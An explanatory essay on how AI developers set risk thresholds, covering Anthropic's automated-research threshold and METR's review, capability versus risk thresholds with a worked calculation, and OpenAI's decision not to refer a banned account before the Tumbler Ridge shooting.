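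In an earlier assessment, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The danger is no different at 1.97 than at 2, but the public wording put the company clearly below the threshold. METR (2026) also concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk.

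The resulting action is fairly mild. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and assess models' alignment systematically. These measures would be justified at a much lower probability of danger than a halt to development. Anthropic's policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. If rivals carried on regardless, strict measures by one company would avert less harm, so its L for taking them would be lower.

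### Thresholds on capability and on risk

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold measures how fast AI is improving AI, whereas the risk also depends on what happens as a result.

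Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A capability threshold describes something a system can do that would make it too dangerous without further measures. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm, such as how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

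A simple calculation connects the two. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance that a release leads to an attack, and a model with a certain capability would lead to one 5% of the time. The developer can then release the model only if the probability that it has the capability is at most

0.1% / 5% = 2%.

If safeguards cut the 5% to 0.5%, the limit rises to 20%. The model's capability is the same, but the risk is ten times lower. A model can therefore be above a capability threshold and below a risk threshold. A developer who reports only that the model is above the capability threshold has not shown that release is unacceptable.

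Current practice combines capability thresholds with judgements of risk. OpenAI's High classification depends on capability and triggers safeguards. Anthropic uses a threshold on the pace of research, but it also assesses the likelihood of a catastrophe in published risk reports, and METR has reviewed the section on automated research. None of the thresholds described here sets a maximum probability of harm comparable to the 2% in the calculation above. Someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and a capability threshold can obscure that judgement with words such as "meaningfully" and "substantial".

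### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had opened a second account.

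A ban and a referral have different cost ratios. A needless ban takes away someone's access to a chatbot, while a needless referral may bring armed police to an innocent person's door and discourage others from speaking freely. Banning the account without referring it is therefore consistent with the threshold rule. If the reviewers had thought there was a 1% chance of an attack, not referring would imply that L for a referral was at most 99. At 0.1%, L could have been as high as 999.

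M − A includes only the harm that a referral would avert, so L can be close to 999 even though most people would say that a mass shooting is far more than 999 times as bad as a needless police visit. For example, if a shooting is 10,000 times as bad as a needless referral, and a referral would prevent one shooting in ten, L is 1,000 and the threshold is about 0.1%.

Unlike a probability threshold, OpenAI's standard also required planning and imminent danger. Reviewers can look for planning in a conversation, but people may intend violence without describing their plans to a chatbot. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers could have been right that no danger was imminent and still have missed a serious one.

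In the letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new protocol, the company would refer the account it had banned in June. Global News reported that the change had come "several months" before the letter and asked exactly when. If it came before the shooting, reviewing old bans under the new criteria might have led to a referral in time. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

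By April, OpenAI said its standard was to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording now refers to risk instead of planning but still requires imminence. OpenAI may now accept a lower probability of violence, or its reviewers may require the same probability as before but use evidence they previously disregarded, such as signs of intent without a stated target. Only a lower required probability would imply a higher L.

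The reviewers' conclusions in June are disputed. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the reviewers had identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leadership declined. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that no court has tested these claims. The province relies partly on a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist's duty to warn. If courts extended that duty to AI companies, damages would make a miss more expensive for a company and so lower the threshold that is best for the company.

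CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a federal judge ordered the chat logs released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Readers judging the June decision will have to set aside anything written afterwards on the second account, since the reviewers could not have seen it.

### Judging a threshold by its outcome

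Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The shooting shows that the decision was a miss, but not that the threshold was wrong, because any threshold that lets some cases pass will produce some misses.

An outcome is some evidence about how probable it was. If someone had picked this account in advance, an attack would have been ten times as likely with a true risk of 1% as with a true risk of 0.1%. But the public learned about the account because its owner committed murder. If OpenAI had banned 3,000 accounts and correctly given each a 0.1% chance of leading to an attack, there would still have been a 95% chance of at least one attack, and the public would have learned about that account from the news.

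Someone would have to follow all 3,000 accounts to find out whether the estimate was right. About three attacks would suggest a risk of 0.1%, and about 30 would suggest 1%. The same count would show how many harmless people are referred under the new standard for each dangerous one. If OpenAI now refers all accounts that resemble the one it banned in June, and one in 1,000 of their owners would otherwise attack someone, that ratio will be 999 to one.

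A good outcome is even harder to interpret. If nobody uses Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent to build a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the models may never have been capable of helping, or nobody may have seriously tried. A developer who thought a model had a 5% chance of being dangerous would put the chance of no disaster at 95% or higher, with or without safeguards.
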